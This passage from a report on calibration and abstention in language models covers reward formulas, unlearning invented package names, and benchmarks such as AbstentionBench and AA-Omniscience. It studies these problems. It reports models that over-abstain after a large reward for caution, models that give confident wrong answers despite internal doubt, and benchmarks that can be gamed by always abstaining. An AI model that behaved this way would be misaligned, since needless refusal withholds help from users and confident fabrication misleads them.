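| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is best because it gives the largest difference between right and wrong answers. But that measure subtracts only as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. With the penalty of 4 that matches the library suggestion, the model trained with +0.5 scores highest of the three, at about −13, while the model trained with 0 scores −21. All three still score lower than a model that never answers, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way isn't reliable enough to suggest libraries at that threshold.

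The +0.5 result also shows why developers should be careful about how much they reward a description. A large reward for a safe answer made the model stop attempting questions it could have answered.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model trained to abstain at one threshold may be too cautious for a reading list and too bold for a court filing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train the model to state its confidence, *q*, with each answer. The reward is

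*correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 0.7 earns 0.91 if it is right and loses 0.49 if it is wrong, an average of 0.49. A model that states complete certainty earns 1 or loses 1, an average of only 0.40. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

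The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. Its accuracy was 62.1%, slightly below the 63.0% of a model trained only to be right. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only to be right, and accuracy was slightly higher.

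A gap of 0.21 is still too large for the threshold rule. The model remained overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of questions, so a package name it gives with 80% confidence might have only a 60% chance of being right. A developer would have to check how accurate the model's confidence figures are for package names before relying on them.

When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, one version of the method included a short round of fine-tuning on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

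Another common formula for scoring confidence uses logarithms, and its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and states 0.3, its average reward under that formula is about −0.31. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Under the squared formula, an honest attempt averages 0.09, so the model has no reason to give a wrong answer on purpose.

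*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the squared formula by also using the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

If a model reports its confidence accurately, the developer can choose the threshold for naming after training. The same model could then name a library when it is 85% confident but describe a case, rather than name it, even at 95%. It would still need to learn how to write the description, because training it to report confidence doesn't teach that.

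### Unlearning invented package names

Developers can use a package registry to automatically train a model not to invent package names. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues have a model answer coding prompts and list the packages its code needs, and a program looks up each name in a copy of PyPI's index. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the prompt and training continues.

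| | DeepSeek Coder 7B | DeepSeek Coder 16B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names before | 21.23% | 27.75% |
| Invented names after | 2.56% | 6.13% |
| Average coding score before | 66.98 | 77.40 |
| Average coding score after | 68.57 | 73.17 |

These results are much better than those of ordinary fine-tuning, which had halved one model's score on a coding test, but the larger model still lost about four points. A simpler method that only lowers the probability of invented names left the larger model's coding score almost unchanged and reduced its rate of invented names to 13.75%. A developer who can look up names before showing them might prefer the simpler method and use the lookup to catch the remaining invented names.

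The 40 test prompts were also variants of the 20 training prompts, two for each, so the test doesn't show how the models would do on unfamiliar tasks. Rewording the prompts during training helped, since a model trained only on the original wording invented 12.7% of its names, compared with 3.9% after six rounds of rewording.

A more basic problem is that the program checks only whether a package exists. If a model suggests laspy for well logs, training makes that mistake more likely. Training would also reward an invented name that an attacker had since registered, if the copy of PyPI was recent enough to include it. To avoid both problems, a developer would need a list of packages suitable for each task, which is much harder to produce than a copy of PyPI.

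### What developers tell their models

Developers also write rules for their models. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked answers in the same order as the October 2025 version.

Anthropic's instructions have changed more. In its published 2024 system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told the model to tell users to check any particular article, paper or book it cited, because it might have hallucinated the citation. In the 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model to flag names that it can't verify. This is more useful, because a warning on every citation doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

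In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to express more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also criticises vague answers given out of needless caution, and that criticism would apply to a model that describes NumPy when it could name it.

These rules don't set a numerical threshold, and a model may not follow them. In late 2025, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't answer correctly, although OpenAI's own ranking placed giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

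### Tests of whether models know when to stop

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions lack information, rest on a false assumption or have no known answer. In one, a dog's owner states the prednisone dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

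Training two models in AbstentionBench to reason made them worse at abstaining. They abstained about 24% less often, on average, than the models they were based on, and sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but still don't abstain. AbstentionBench tested older models, including GPT-4o and o1, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models behave.

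The test also covers only part of the choice between a name and a description. Most of the questions where a model should abstain have no definite answer, but the borehole request has one that the model may or may not remember. The judge counts caveats and partial answers as abstentions, so it can't distinguish a careful description from a bare "I don't know". The main results measure how often a model abstains when it should, so a model that always abstained would score perfectly. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, which can expose this strategy if the tester reports those results too.

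HalluLens (Bang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem of invented names. One part uses questions about made-up things, such as animals, medicines and businesses, to measure how often a model treats them as real. Another part measures how often a model refuses questions that have an answer.

AA-Omniscience is the most useful of the three for comparing current models. It has 6,000 questions in fields including law, health and software, and some require a name, such as a Privy Council case from 2020 on a particular point of contract law. Models answer without a search tool, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.50.

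When the test first appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. By the beginning of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so this change doesn't explain the improvement.

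The published figures are enough to work out roughly how two of these models reached their scores. The last column shows what they would have scored with the penalty for a 0.80 threshold:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Published score | Score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | −20 |

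Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the test, but Gemini made about a fifth as many mistakes. Claude would outscore Gemini only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. With the court filing's penalty of 99, both would score much lower than a model that declined every question. The instructions didn't give the size of the penalty, though, and the models might have answered fewer questions if the instructions had set a higher target.

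An error rate can be misleading without the other figures. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, but it wasn't among the top three by score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It had presumably learned few of the answers and declined to answer nearly all of the other questions.

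Benchmark makers have started to adopt the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its main index (*Intelligence Benchmarking*), so wrong answers now count against a model's overall ranking. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis also lets models decline to answer the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know".

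### A checklist for a fair test

A test of whether a model chooses well between naming and describing should do the following:

- Count wrong real names, such as laspy, as errors, which takes more than a registry check.
- Report right answers and refusals beside the error rate, which a model can keep very low by declining almost everything.
- Include things that the model knows well, such as NumPy, so that needless descriptions lower its score. Obscure things should have their own results, since an average can hide a high error rate for them.
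- Include requests for things that don't exist, and some where the user supplies a wrong name.
- State the confidence target in the prompt and repeat the test with a low one and a high one.
- Run the test with and without a search tool. With the tool, record whether the model opened a page that supports its answer.
- Use tasks that differ from the training prompts in more than their wording.
- Publish the number of answers of each kind, so that a hospital or a law firm can apply its own penalty.
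- Give the descriptions to people who need the thing, and count how many find the right one, how many pick a wrong one and how long they take. Compare them with people who have only the original request.
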